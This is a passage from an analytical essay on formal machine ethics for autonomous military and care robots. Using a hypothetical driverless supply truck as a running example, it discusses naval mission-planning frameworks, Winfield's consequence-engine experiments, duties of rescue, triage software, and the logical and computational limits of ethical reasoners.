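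These missions are meant to preserve human control, but two features weaken it. First, Brutzman and colleagues allowed a commander to authorise critical steps in advance, so a robot might fire on permission given hours earlier. Second, according to the key on Brutzman and McGhee's diagrams, a phase with no failure branch treats failure as success. If planners forget to specify what happens when a warning doesn't go out, the robot carries on as though the pirates had heard it, when it would be safer to stop and report.

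The **hospital ship mission** starts with an enemy who secretly fixes transmitters to a hospital ship in port. They imitate the signals of a hostile warship, to trick a defending swarm of robots into attacking it. The group drew two versions of the defence:

| Step | Immediate reaction | Deliberate checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives threat signals above a set strength | Receives the same signals |
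| 2 | Moves towards the source | Moves towards the source |
| 3 | Attacks | Classifies the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown |
| 4 | – | Asks a human to confirm the attack |
| 5 | – | Gets a refusal, alerts all forces and searches for the intruders |
| Result | May damage or sink the hospital ship | The hospital ship is safe |

The second version follows the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist. The first leaves out "orient", the step where the robot identifies what it sees. Brutzman and colleagues called the resulting attack a war crime, although a genuine mistake is not automatically one. They also argued that checking speeds up the defence, because the defenders start looking for the real enemy sooner.

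This comparison is an illustration, not an experiment. The planners gave the first robot no way to recognise a hospital ship, so the trick was bound to work. A fairer test would also include a real warship, because every second spent checking would then give the warship time to fire. Still, the point about predictable reactions also applies to a truck that always brakes for people.

### Qualifying a robot like a sailor

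US sailors must qualify for a task before performing it on their own, and Brutzman and colleagues proposed the same for robots. Their four qualification levels correspond to the four missions.

| Level | Example | What the robot may do once qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Sailor overboard | Help people while working closely with the commander |
| 2. Intermediate | Search and rescue | Help people far from the commander |
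| 3. Advanced | Pirates | Use lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint |
| 4. Operational standard | Protecting the fleet | Do the same against an enemy who jams or deceives, with a human confirming identification and authorising lethal force |

The scale suits armed naval robots better than supply trucks. V0 seems to belong at level 1 because it has no weapon and its commander is nearby, but it may meet a decoy, and tests for deception begin only at level 4. An army adopting these levels would need to grade its trucks by what they might encounter as well as what they carry.

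### What has been to sea

Only the older systems, Phoenix and Aries, were used in sea trials, and they had no ethical constraints and no third result beyond success and failure. When Brutzman and colleagues wrote their report, the tri-state rescue mission had run only as an interactive simulation. A comment in the Naval Postgraduate School's code reads, "Currently the 'robot' is a human." The program printed each order on a screen, and a person typed in whether it had succeeded, failed or hit an exception.

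Such runs can test the branches properly, because the strategic layer receives the same three results whether a drone or a person at a keyboard supplies them. They don't show whether a drone would notice a sailor in rough water, or a helicopter it was about to obstruct. Brutzman and colleagues also acknowledged that they still needed to demonstrate the full method, including the ontology check, on all the missions, so their conclusion that ethical control over long distances "is now possible" seems premature.

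The 2022 paper explained that the group had rejected Prolog for checking missions because Prolog queries might be undecidable. It also relaxed an earlier restriction on loops, allowing them if each has a time limit. This is sensible for rescue, where a robot may have to search the same water several times. The paper claimed "tested operational maturity" for the framework, but the sea trials it cited were those of Phoenix and Aries. In October 2022, *SailorOverboard.xml* (Brutzman, 2022) turned the rescue mission into a template for a course on networks of autonomous vehicles.

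### An answerable commander and a limited plan

The best argument for the approach is that it helps commanders foresee what the drone will attempt, and people can fairly be held responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen. A commander who has read all 15 branches of the rescue mission knows what the drone will attempt after each result, but could hardly predict what a theorem prover would derive from hundreds of rules. But reading the branches does not show how each phase will go. The commander knows that the drone will track the sailor once it has found him, but not whether it will mistake a buoy for him.

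Brutzman and colleagues acknowledged two assumptions: that the robot can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, and that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. These are the two hardest parts of the convoy case. According to its summary, a Naval Postgraduate School project aimed to demonstrate that no technological limit prevents robots from being held to the same kind of ethical constraints as people. That is plausible for a constraint that a sensor can measure, such as "stay 1,000 metres from other vessels", but much less plausible for "do not harm civilians".

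The convoy's commander could still use the method. For crossing the town, the commander might order V0 to follow the truck ahead, with the constraint that nobody may be within its stopping distance. If an exception occurred, V0 would brake, sound its horn and report. Another commander might have it slow down instead. Either way, a named officer would have made the decision before departure, with time to ask a lawyer and to lower the convoy's speed.

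Suppose the convoy is already under fire when the man steps out, and the order also forbids stopping under fire. Both constraints are about to fail. The exception leads to the same next step whichever constraint triggered it, unless the planners gave each constraint its own branch or wrote a separate phase for this combination. Ethan would request new routes from its planner, but a robot with fixed orders can only follow the branch it has. If that branch is "halt and await further orders", V0 stops during the ambush.

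## Deciding when to help

Formal machine ethics offers much more guidance on how to keep a supply truck from hitting a wounded man at the roadside than on whether the truck should stop to help him. Stopping would interrupt its delivery, whereas the drone in the Naval Postgraduate School's rescue mission has the job of searching for a sailor.

### An open-ended duty

Two possible rules for V0 are "run nobody over" and "help the wounded". V0 can usually follow the first rule for everyone at once, but the second creates competing duties, because a truck that can avoid hitting a hundred wounded people may have room for only two on its cargo bed.

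The second rule also leaves out most of what a program needs. It doesn't specify whether helping means radioing the man's position, dropping a first-aid kit, shielding him from gunfire or carrying him to a surgeon. It has no deadline, so a truck that is due to pass again tomorrow has arguably not broken it yet. It doesn't specify which truck should help if five driverless trucks pass the same man. All five have a duty to stop, though one would be enough, and if each leaves him to the next, he gets no help.

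Conditional obligation, the two-place operator O(q/p), can narrow the duty:

> O(help / wounded and able and cost below c)

Each of these conditions is easy to write down but hard to put into practice. The software has to recognise a casualty, the engineers have to give the truck a way to help, and somebody has to set the limit c.

GCN, a US news site on government technology, described a case in which helping would require a serious sacrifice. An army robot taking medicine to a field hospital comes across a wounded soldier and must decide whether to drop its cargo and carry him. The example came from Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, who led a project on moral decisions by robots for the US Office of Naval Research.

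Suppose, using invented numbers, that picking the soldier up raises his chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.8, and that the delay lowers each waiting patient's chance by 0.05. Stopping then saves more lives on average if fewer than eight patients are waiting. The robot's cameras can detect the soldier but not the patients, so the hospital would have to send the number of patients waiting. Radioing the soldier's position would hardly affect the mission, however, and a rule could require it every time.

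GCN's reporter thought the technical requirements were modest in principle. Programmers would need to write sufficiently sophisticated logic and anticipate as many conditions as they could. Anticipating the conditions is most of the difficulty, since nobody can list in advance all those in which someone might need help. Scheutz said the people who deploy the robots would choose the rules, which he expected to comply with international humanitarian law.

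US military doctrine already assigns part of this decision to ground commanders. *The Ethics of Robotic, Autonomous, and Unmanned Systems Technologies in Life-Saving Roles* (Ramiccio, 2017), a paper for the US Naval War College, distinguishes medical evacuation, which uses designated transport with medical attendants, from casualty evacuation, which uses whatever is available. V0 could do only casualty evacuation. Ground commanders control the vehicles used for this, so a truck that diverted itself to a wounded man would make a decision that doctrine leaves to its commander.

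Ramiccio wanted the US military to use robots to save lives, and asked readers to imagine people dying because it was unwilling to. He assumed that the machines had passed all their tests. The armed forces were working on some of the necessary equipment. In 2012, a NATO group had drawn up safety standards for cargo drones that might carry casualties when the opportunity arose. The US Navy was developing a device to fit under a stretcher and keep a critically injured patient stable for at least two to six hours without a skilled carer. Equipment like this would change what a truck can do, and therefore what a conditional duty requires of it.

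### Rescue at sea

Buyers and designers can avoid a duty that depends on ability by leaving that ability out of the machine. Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, found this problem in the law of naval war. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the warring parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick. If the only vessel near enough is a robot with no means of rescue, there may be no possible measures to take. Sparrow and colleagues therefore argued that designers should give naval robots above a certain size some ability to help with rescue.

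They gave four reasons for the duty to rescue people at sea. It works as a kind of insurance, since anyone at sea may end up in the water and most ships will seldom have to stop for someone. Families need to learn what happened to the missing and, if possible, to bury them. The expectation of rescue gives hope to people who would otherwise have none. The duty also recognises that an enemy sailor in the water has stopped fighting and is just a person in need. The engineers who design a robot have less at stake than sailors do, because they are unlikely ever to need its help.

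At sea, the duty applies only once fighting in the area has paused or ended, and it doesn't require a crew to take disproportionate risks. Sparrow and colleagues cited a 1942 case that tested these limits. After an Allied attack on a German submarine that was rescuing survivors of the liner *Laconia*, Admiral Karl Dönitz forbade his crews to rescue anyone. On land, they noted, the duty to assist the wounded applies continuously, so V0's commander could not wait for the battle to end before considering it.

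One objection to the proposal by Sparrow and colleagues is that nobody expects a torpedo, a mine or a cruise missile to rescue its victims. They replied that those weapons destroy themselves when they attack, whereas many naval robots will carry weapons and remain after an attack. Some may also operate alone for months, far from any crewed ship. Until recently, only a vessel or aircraft with a human commander on board could rescue people, so nobody asked whether older weapons should be able to.

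A critic could also say that robots are tools and that the duty belongs to the states and people who use them. Sparrow and colleagues considered treating large robots as vessels, with the same obligations as other ships, but their argument does not depend on this. They reply that if the duty belongs to people, those people need equipment that lets them carry it out. This seems their best reply, because it holds whether or not a robot can have duties and whatever its legal status.

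Rescue equipment also makes a robot larger, slower and more expensive, and a submarine that releases a life raft may give away its position. Sparrow and colleagues answered that the laws of war exist to make armies and navies do things they would rather not do. The usual excuse for leaving people in the water, danger to the crew, also carries less weight when there is no crew. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, had reached the same conclusion, but noted that losing the robot may endanger friendly forces relying on it, a concern that also applies to supply trucks. They still expected states to struggle to persuade other countries that a machine's safety should come before the lives of people in the sea.

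The moral case for a design duty is stronger than the legal one. Article 18 does not mention ship design, and Sparrow and colleagues conceded that the history of mines and torpedoes gives little support for reading such a duty into it. They suggested that readers who rejected that interpretation could treat the duty as a new one, supported by the same reasons.

They proposed three levels of capability, which translate fairly easily to land:

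| Capability | At sea | Equivalent for a supply truck |
|---|---|---|
| Find and report | Detect life rafts or lit life jackets and send their position to any forces nearby | Radio the position of a casualty |
| Leave supplies | Launch rafts and flotation devices | Drop a first-aid kit, water or a radio |
| Carry | Take survivors aboard a large vessel, perhaps as prisoners | Take the casualty on the cargo bed |

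Finding a single swimmer is very difficult, even at the first level. Sparrow and colleagues thought the third level was probably beyond the technology of 2017, because the vessel would have to stop survivors from seizing or sabotaging it and would depend on them to look after one another. A truck has the same problem with anyone who can climb aboard, and it cannot lift a wounded man. The first level is the easiest to formalise, as O(report/casualty detected), with an exception when a radio signal would expose the convoy.

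### The consequence engine

None of this would help a machine notice that someone is about to need help. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a small robot that could predict this. Its consequence engine simulates each action the robot might take next and estimates what would happen to the robot and to anyone nearby. It then scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

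They explained it with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

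Under the engine's ethical rule, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot goes right and causes a minor collision to prevent a fatal fall.

The program treats standing still as an action like any other, with its own predicted result, so it doesn't need to distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it. The rule also doesn't limit how much damage a machine should accept to protect a person. A robot following it would destroy itself to reduce the danger to someone from 4 to 3, and a truck following it would drive into a ditch to save someone from a bruise.

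Winfield and colleagues ran the experiments with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine. A second robot, H, stood in for the human and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect. H could sense and avoid obstacles, so A could divert it by getting in its way.

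Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves for A, each ten seconds ahead. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, which allowed 300 seconds of simulation in each half-second cycle. It ran on a laptop, and an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions. In ten seconds, A could move at most a metre, while V0 at 50 km/h would cover about 140 metres. The engine also assumed that H would walk in a straight line, which not everyone on a street does.

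Dennis and colleagues explained that the robot gave each move a weighted score based on how close it took A to its destination, how close it brought A to the "humans", and whether it put A or one of the "humans" in danger. The robot then chose the move with the highest score. It did not apply the two-part rule quite as written, because whether a "human" always came first depended on the weights.

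On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When one "human", H, was present, A left its route, intercepted H and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run, although the paper does not state how many runs there were.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", H2. Both started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gave the results of the 33 runs:

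- In 16 runs, A saved one of the two.
- In 3 runs, A saved both.
- In 14 runs, A saved neither.

### Why the robot saved neither

Winfield wrote that A had enough time to rescue one of the "humans" in those 14 runs. The videos showed it start towards one, detect the danger to the other almost immediately, and turn round. By the time it stopped changing direction, it could not reach either.

The two dangers were almost equal, and the engine made each calculation without any record of what A was already doing, so a tiny change in position could reverse the choice half a second later. The successful runs depended on luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment, and the engine sometimes detected one danger clearly before the other. In the three best runs, A dealt with the first "human" so quickly that it still had time for the second.

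Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That division of labour is reasonable, but a coin toss would probably have saved more "humans". The robot would have had to toss the coin once and stick to the result, because tossing it every half second would make the wavering worse. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Isaac Asimov had already described this approach in a novel, where a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and does not reconsider.

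Never switching would also be a mistake, since H might turn away from the hole without help. An engineer could let the robot switch only if the new option is better by some margin. V0 would need a similar rule, because a truck that kept switching the direction of its swerve might be more dangerous than one that just braked.

A proof about individual decisions could miss this fault. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* reports that, to verify the engine, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had to convert its scores into logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or the robot suffered it. But A saved nobody in the failed runs, even though it may have chosen the best available move every half second. Engineers would also have to prove a property of the whole sequence of moves, such as that A reaches at least one "human" whenever it has time to, and this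 requires a model of how the robots move.

Winfield and colleagues did not claim that robot A was ethical in a sense an ethicist would accept. In a reply to a comment on his blog, Winfield called the robot "in a sense" pathological, because it could only behave as its program required. A later version of the engine ran on small humanoid Nao robots and evaluated a sample of possible moves instead of a whole grid.

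### Double effect and the two "humans"

Martin Mose Bentzen, a Danish philosopher, proposed solving A's dilemma with the doctrine of double effect. He combined John Horty's logic of agency with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's models of causation, and added intentions and numerical values. The doctrine then permits an action exactly when a particular formula is true in the model.

The doctrine fairly clearly permits A to save either H or H2, but not to stand still. If A heads for H, it intends a good effect, H's safety. A does not intend H2's fall, and the fall is not a means to saving H, because A could save H just as well if H2 were not there. The same reasoning applies to saving H2. Standing still has no good effect for A to intend.

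In the clause that weighs good against bad, the program has to count only the harm that A's action adds. If A does nothing, both people die, so the rescue saves one life and adds no deaths. If the program counted H2's fall as a harm that the rescue causes, one life saved minus one life lost would be zero, and the rescue would not pass.

This rules out paralysis, but the program still has two permitted actions and no basis for choosing between them. A would need a tie-break and a way to keep to it, which the doctrine does not provide.

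Double effect also causes trouble in the case with only one person. When the robot bumps into someone to keep them out of the hole, the bump is the means of saving them. If a bump counts as harm, the ban on harmful means forbids the rescue. Most people would surely accept a bruise to save their life, so a reasoner for rescue robots needs an exception for a small harm that prevents a greater harm to the same person.

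### One medical kit for two soldiers

The Rensselaer group's RAIR Lab called the failure of Winfield's robot unacceptable and built its own version of the problem. In a simulated two-dimensional world, a robot with a duty to give medical kits to injured soldiers meets two of them but has only one kit.

Standard deontic logic cannot handle this conflict. Let g₁ and g₂ stand for giving the whole kit to the first and the second soldier. The robot's duties are O(g₁) and O(g₂), but it can't fulfill both, so O(g₁ → not g₂) also holds. O(not g₂) follows by distribution, which contradicts O(g₂) under the no-conflict axiom. As with V0 after its collision, the program could then prove anything.

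The RAIR Lab's robot uses a version of the deontic cognitive event calculus to detect that it faces a dilemma. It first looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the kit in half, and adopts one if it satisfies the robot's duties well enough. If it finds none, it makes itself choose one soldier. This is an advance on the consequence engine, which could not represent a dilemma and so could not respond to one.

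Whether half a kit is a good solution depends on medicine. Suppose a soldier survives with probability *f* if he gets the full kit, *h* if he gets half and *n* if he gets nothing. Dividing the kit saves more lives on average only if

> 2h > f + n

With *f* at 0.9 and *n* at 0.1, dividing the kit saves more lives on average only if half a kit gives each man a better than even chance of survival. That is plausible for bandages but not for a single tourniquet. Testing whether a solution satisfies the duties "well enough" can lead to a different choice. If the threshold were 0.4, the robot would divide a kit that gave each soldier a 0.45 chance, saving 0.9 lives on average instead of the 1.0 it would save by giving one man the whole kit. A commander might still prefer to divide it because that treats both men equally, but people would have to decide that in advance.

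### Beyond duty

Some ways of helping are admirable but not required, and philosophers call them supererogatory. A soldier who runs through gunfire to rescue a stranger has done more than his duty, and nobody would blame him for staying under cover. Standard deontic logic can express only that he has no duty to go and no duty to stay, so it can't distinguish his choice from a morally neutral one, such as choosing between two parking spaces.

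Selmer Bringsjord proposed an ethical hierarchy for robots and people that includes acts beyond duty as well as obligatory and forbidden ones. A program could then choose the morally better of two permitted actions, even though no rule requires it. This would be useful for an empty truck returning to the depot, which could pick up a casualty with little disruption.

The extra level needs a limit. If the program always took the best permitted action, acts beyond duty would in effect become duties, and a loaded truck might abandon its supplies whenever it could help someone along the route. A human volunteer decides how much to give up, but V0's commander would have to set that limit for it, or the truck could report what it might do and wait for permission.

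The Rensselaer group found that its program for double effect mishandled self-sacrifice. The clause that forbids an agent to push a man in front of the trolley also forbids the agent to jump in front of it, because the agent's own death would be the means of saving the others. Most people judge the two acts very differently, so the group extended its formal model to let an agent accept harm to itself that it may not impose on someone else.

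This matters less for V0 than it might seem. If V0 parks between a wounded man and a machine gun, the loss falls on the army that owns the truck and on the soldiers waiting for its cargo. If a casualty is already on board, V0 would be sacrificing him as well. It seems clearer to count these losses as harm to other people than as V0's own sacrifice.

### Deciding as a chosen medic would

Medics routinely choose between casualties, a task called triage. They rank the wounded by urgency, chance of survival and the supplies available, and experienced medics often disagree. In 2022, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, launched In the Moment, a programme to build software for such decisions, starting with battlefield triage.

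The programme's researchers present a trusted person with triage scenarios and use the answers to estimate how much weight that person gives to various considerations. The software then tries to decide new cases as that person would, rather than looking for a single correct answer. An alignment score measures how closely the software's pattern of choices matches the person's. The programme also examines whether people are more willing to hand decisions to software that shares their priorities.

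In 2024, researchers at Kitware, a US software company, published 62 such scenarios labelled with six attributes, including fairness and moral desert (the idea that people who behaved well should come first). They used written instructions to steer large language models towards a high or low level of each attribute.

This approach avoids the Rensselaer group's 2006 requirement that somebody be able to state the governing principles in plain language. A medic can supply examples without having a theory of triage. But a few dozen scenarios cannot cover every situation, and when the software makes a bad choice, it has no explicit rule that an investigator could find and correct.

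A high alignment score means that the software decides like the chosen medic, even if the medic is wrong. Suppose he treats his own side's wounded before enemy soldiers with worse injuries. Software that copied him perfectly would do the same, although the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. A rule-based check could reject that ordering before anyone acted on it, and still let the software follow the medic's priorities when medical needs are equal.

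## Where formal ethical reasoners fail

The theme of a 2023 international conference on deontic logic was the limits of automated behaviour. The preface to its proceedings, *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), lists some well-known limits, including incompatible ethical theories, conflicts between rules and computation time. The organisers thought that machine ethics had overlooked others, such as the paradoxes that let V0 prove anything once it has hit the man. Engineers cannot remove the few limits that are theorems, but they can at least reduce the rest, which depend on sensors, numbers and rules that people chose.

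### A question no program can always answer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) used four versions of the trolley problem to look for a moral choice with one right answer that no computer can reliably identify. In the first, every choice injures someone, so there is no right answer. In the second, shooting a villainess who is ready to throw the switch seems to be the only way to protect some workers, but she is about to repent. In the third, she is already pulling the lever, but the switch has rusted solid. In both of these cases the right choice is not to shoot, but neither a human nor a robot could know that.

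The fourth version removes ignorance and chance. The railway installs an automatic switch, and the engineer who wrote its software is the same villainess, who says she has reformed. She hands over the complete source code. A robot guard must hold her until it works out whether the software could ever, for any sequence of signals, send a train onto a track where people are working. The robot should keep her in custody if the software could do this and release her if it could not. The code alone determines the answer, and the robot has no deadline.

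The robot's task is impossible because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a decider, A, existed, a programmer could use it to build a program C that takes the text of any program B and runs A to find out whether B stops when given its own text. C then loops forever if A outputs "stops", and stops if A outputs "does not stop". When C is given its own text, A's output is therefore wrong in both cases. This contradicts the assumption that A always decides correctly, so A cannot exist.

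Switch software is not supposed to stop, and the engineer also promises that hers is fast, handling any signal of length *n* in at most *cn* + *c* steps for some constant *c*. That rules out endless loops and seems to make the robot's job easier. Englert and colleagues proved that it does not:

1. Take any program B and any input y.
2. Write switch software that reads a signal of length *n* and simulates the first *n* steps of B on y.
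3. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train at the workers. Otherwise it sets the switch safely.

This software always finishes quickly. A deadly signal exists exactly when B eventually stops on y, because a long enough signal gives the simulation time to reach the point where B stops. A robot that could always recognise malicious switch software could therefore solve the halting problem.

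The argument is valid, and faster computers will not change its conclusion. The robot could try one signal after another and would eventually find a deadly one if the software were malicious. But if the software were harmless, the search would never end, and an innocent engineer would stay in custody.

Englert and colleagues admitted that the case is artificial, but hidden code is a real problem. The Michelangelo virus took effect only on a certain date, and analysts found that some versions of the German authorities' surveillance software contained functions that would have violated the constitution if activated. A defence ministry that buys components from a foreign company might want to recheck all their software, but the theorem rules out a general method for doing so. In another of the paper's scenarios, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving cars that travel in convoys,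 and army drones must land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the code and use deadly force only if it is malicious.

The theorem shows that every such checker fails on some program, but not how often. Englert and colleagues noted that even "most programs" is hard to define, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportions depend on how they are encoded. V0's problem is also different because it has to predict what will happen in the next two seconds, and a program can answer any question about a fixed number of computing steps by simulating them.

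Englert and colleagues offer the best reply to their own argument. They recommended that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that the software meets the specification. A computer can always finish checking such a proof, even though finding one may be impossible. The robot guard could then release the engineer when she produced a valid proof. An honest engineer who couldn't find one would still be held, because the rule has changed from "hold her if the code is malicious" to "hold her unless she can prove that it is safe". An army should probably want the second rule anyway for a weapon or a truck.

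Theorem provers can be useful despite undecidability. As Bringsjord and colleagues pointed out, researchers routinely apply them to problems that are undecidable in general.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a stronger conclusion from the halting problem. The paper requires a moral agent to analyse new information and reach a new decision in time in every scenario. Nobody can prove that a machine which learns its ethics will always do this, so the paper concludes that it cannot be a full moral agent. An engineer could add a timer that forces a default action, but the paper rejects this, arguing that letting events continue as previously decided is not acting morally. Hardly any human would meet that standard, since people also freeze in emergencies. Englert and colleagues were more careful and made no claim about whether a human guard could do better than the robot.

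### Problems that take too long

A program could eventually answer many moral questions, but too late to be useful. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, studied how the computation required grows as the questions get bigger.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*³. If the number grows like 2ⁿ, the problem is intractable. Stenseke illustrates intractability with a salad bar. A diner cannot find the best salad by rating each ingredient separately, because sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious alone but horrible together. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take 34 years.

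Winfield's consequence engine avoided this growth by comparing about 30 single moves every half second. Planning ten seconds ahead would have meant comparing every sequence of 20 such moves, which is 30²⁰ sequences, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. Comparing single moves kept the robot fast, but also let it waver between two "humans" until it could reach neither.

Stenseke found difficulties in all three of the main families of ethical theory. The last column compares his findings with designs described earlier.

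| Basis of the judgement | Sources of difficulty, according to Stenseke | How a working design avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Combinations of actions; uncertain causes; surroundings that change or that the agent sees only in part | The consequence engine simulates a few moves |
| Rules | General rules; the choices of other agents; the logic itself; the meaning of moral terms | The ethical governor checks a fixed list of constraints |
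| Virtue | Learning good conduct from experience | DARPA's programme copies one medic's priorities |

He concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. The result concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Part of it rests on P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved. If the conjecture is true, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly. Testing whether a set of rules can all be satisfied at once is one of the hardest problems of this kind, even in simple propositional logic. The test is harder still in richer logics, and undecidability was one reason the designers of the submarine Phoenix gave up its theorem prover.

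The usual solution is to approximate. A diner can choose every ingredient that scores above some threshold, which takes only *n* steps but can combine ingredients that clash, such as tomatoes and pineapple. Similarly, braking hard and swerving may each be safe but overturn a loaded truck when combined, and a program that scores actions separately would miss this. Engineers can add a check for that pair, but twenty possible actions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Unless the engineers know something about how actions combine, any group they leave out could be the best or the worst, so an approximation can't guarantee that no better option exists.

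The same limits apply to people, to the extent that human thinking is a kind of computation. Stenseke used this to argue that complexity should also influence what a moral theory can reasonably require of anyone. Neither a self-driving truck nor a human driver with two seconds to act can find the best of all possible plans, and his result doesn't show which would come closer.

### Valid proofs from false beliefs

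Suppose V0, an autonomous truck, has rules that require it to brake for a person and forbid it to stop for debris. Its vision system misclassifies a crouching man as a bag of rubbish. The theorem prover then correctly proves from the rules and this wrong classification that V0 must not stop, and the truck runs him over.

It would help if the program kept track of uncertainty. Suppose the image software gives a one in ten chance that the object is a person. A reasoner that accepts only the most likely label treats the object as debris. With the invented figures used earlier for the convoy, driving on would cause 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 expected deaths, while stopping would cause 0.08 if the chance of an ambush were 0.02. The truck should therefore stop, even though the object is probably debris.

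The ranking of possible worlds that repaired standard deontic logic can also give the wrong answer when outcomes are uncertain. The logician Lou Goble described this problem, which he calls preemption, in the abstract of a talk for the 2023 conference. Braking would prevent a collision. If V0 does not brake, it will hit the man unless he leaps clear, which is very unlikely. The best outcome is that V0 keeps moving and he leaps clear, so a program that considers only the best possible world concludes that V0 ought not to brake. The repaired logic gave the right answer earlier only because that outcome had been ruled out completely. Goble proposed three ways to address the problem and acknowledged that each has drawbacks.

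Michael Giancola and his colleagues at Rensselaer added degrees of belief to the group's logic. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a reasoner that could handle conflicting reports by giving each statement a probability or a strength, revising its conclusions as reports arrive, and carrying on when it cannot resolve a contradiction. They also required every uncertain inference to follow a pattern that a machine can check, like a step in a mathematical proof.

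They compared this with OSCAR, an earlier program by the philosopher John Pollock. Each statement given to OSCAR has a strength from 0 to 1, and an argument built only on stronger statements can defeat a weaker one. If one truck reports a person with strength 0.8 and another reports debris with strength 0.7, the report of a person defeats the report of debris. If the strengths are swapped, the report of debris defeats the report of a person, although a report of a person at 0.7 should surely stop a truck. Strength of belief is not enough to settle what to do, because mistaking a person for debris is much worse than mistaking debris for a person.

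Both approaches also need someone to supply the strengths. If five trucks carry the same camera and image software, the same error may cause all five to report debris, and a program that treats the reports as independent counts each one as further evidence.

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, replaced yes-or-no rules with amounts. Their filter measures how badly an action would violate each norm, multiplies each violation by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, Ψ. It then changes the machine's proposed action *u*₀ to the action *u* that minimises

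> (u − u₀)² + η(Ψ + ρΩ)

where η determines how strongly the norms count. The term Ω represents uncertainty. It equals 1 minus the probability of the likeliest classification, and ρ is its weight.

In a simulation, four agents crossed a shared space on their way to separate goals. Without a filter, they came too close together in 18.7% of time steps. A filter that checked each agent separately lowered this only to 17.9%, while one that also checked pairs and the whole group lowered it to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. The result is relevant to convoys, where each truck can follow its own rules while the column as a whole does something dangerous.

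The filter doesn't solve the problem of the crouching man. If the image software classifies him as rubbish with 99% confidence, Ω is only 0.01, so the filter adds almost no caution. Graded norms can also produce only partial compliance. Suppose V0 proposes to drive at 10 metres per second, the norm requires a stop, and Ψ equals the truck's speed. If we ignore Ω, the formula gives a speed of 10 − η/2, so with η at 10, V0 hits the man at 5 metres per second. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes people can specify the norms in advance.

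### Degrees of being dressed

Some words in a rule are vague even when the facts are certain. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in the 1960s, allows a statement to be true to any degree between 0 and 1. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies it to a care robot whose patient asks it to open the curtains. The robot should open them if she is dressed or "highly distressed", and otherwise leave them closed.

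The patient decides how much each kind of clothing contributes to being dressed. In the example, a dress counts 1, sleepwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4, and socks or a hat about 0.1. She counts as dressed if the total is at least 0.8. The algorithm adds each distinct value only once, presumably so that several pairs of socks don't count as being dressed. But a patient who gave her shirt and her trousers 0.5 each would count as undressed while wearing both, because the algorithm would add 0.5 only once.

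For distress, the program sorts age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into three overlapping levels each. Every combination of levels has a rule that gives low, medium or high distress, with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The program takes a weighted average:

> D\* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here Dᵢ is rule *i*'s distress value, and wᵢ is how well the patient's measurements fit that rule, judged by the measurement that fits worst. In the worked example D\* is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although the patient is undressed. At a threshold of 0.65 it would have left them closed.

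Someone still has to choose that threshold, the boundaries of each level and the result for each of 81 combinations. Fuzzy logic makes these choices explicit, which is better than hiding them in the word "highly". It suits vague terms such as "too close" or "emergency" better than it suits uncertainty about whether there is a man in the road. If V0 is 30% sure that a shape is a person, the truck needs to treat that figure as a probability, not as the degree to which the shape is a person.

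Dyoub and Lisi (2025) showed in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* how much a formal check can miss. Their care robot decides what to do when a patient refuses medicine. It uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental state to estimate the risk, then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries at once. They converted the robot's 12 rules into a Petri net, a diagram of which rules can lead to which others, and found no gaps, contradictions, loops or redundant rules.

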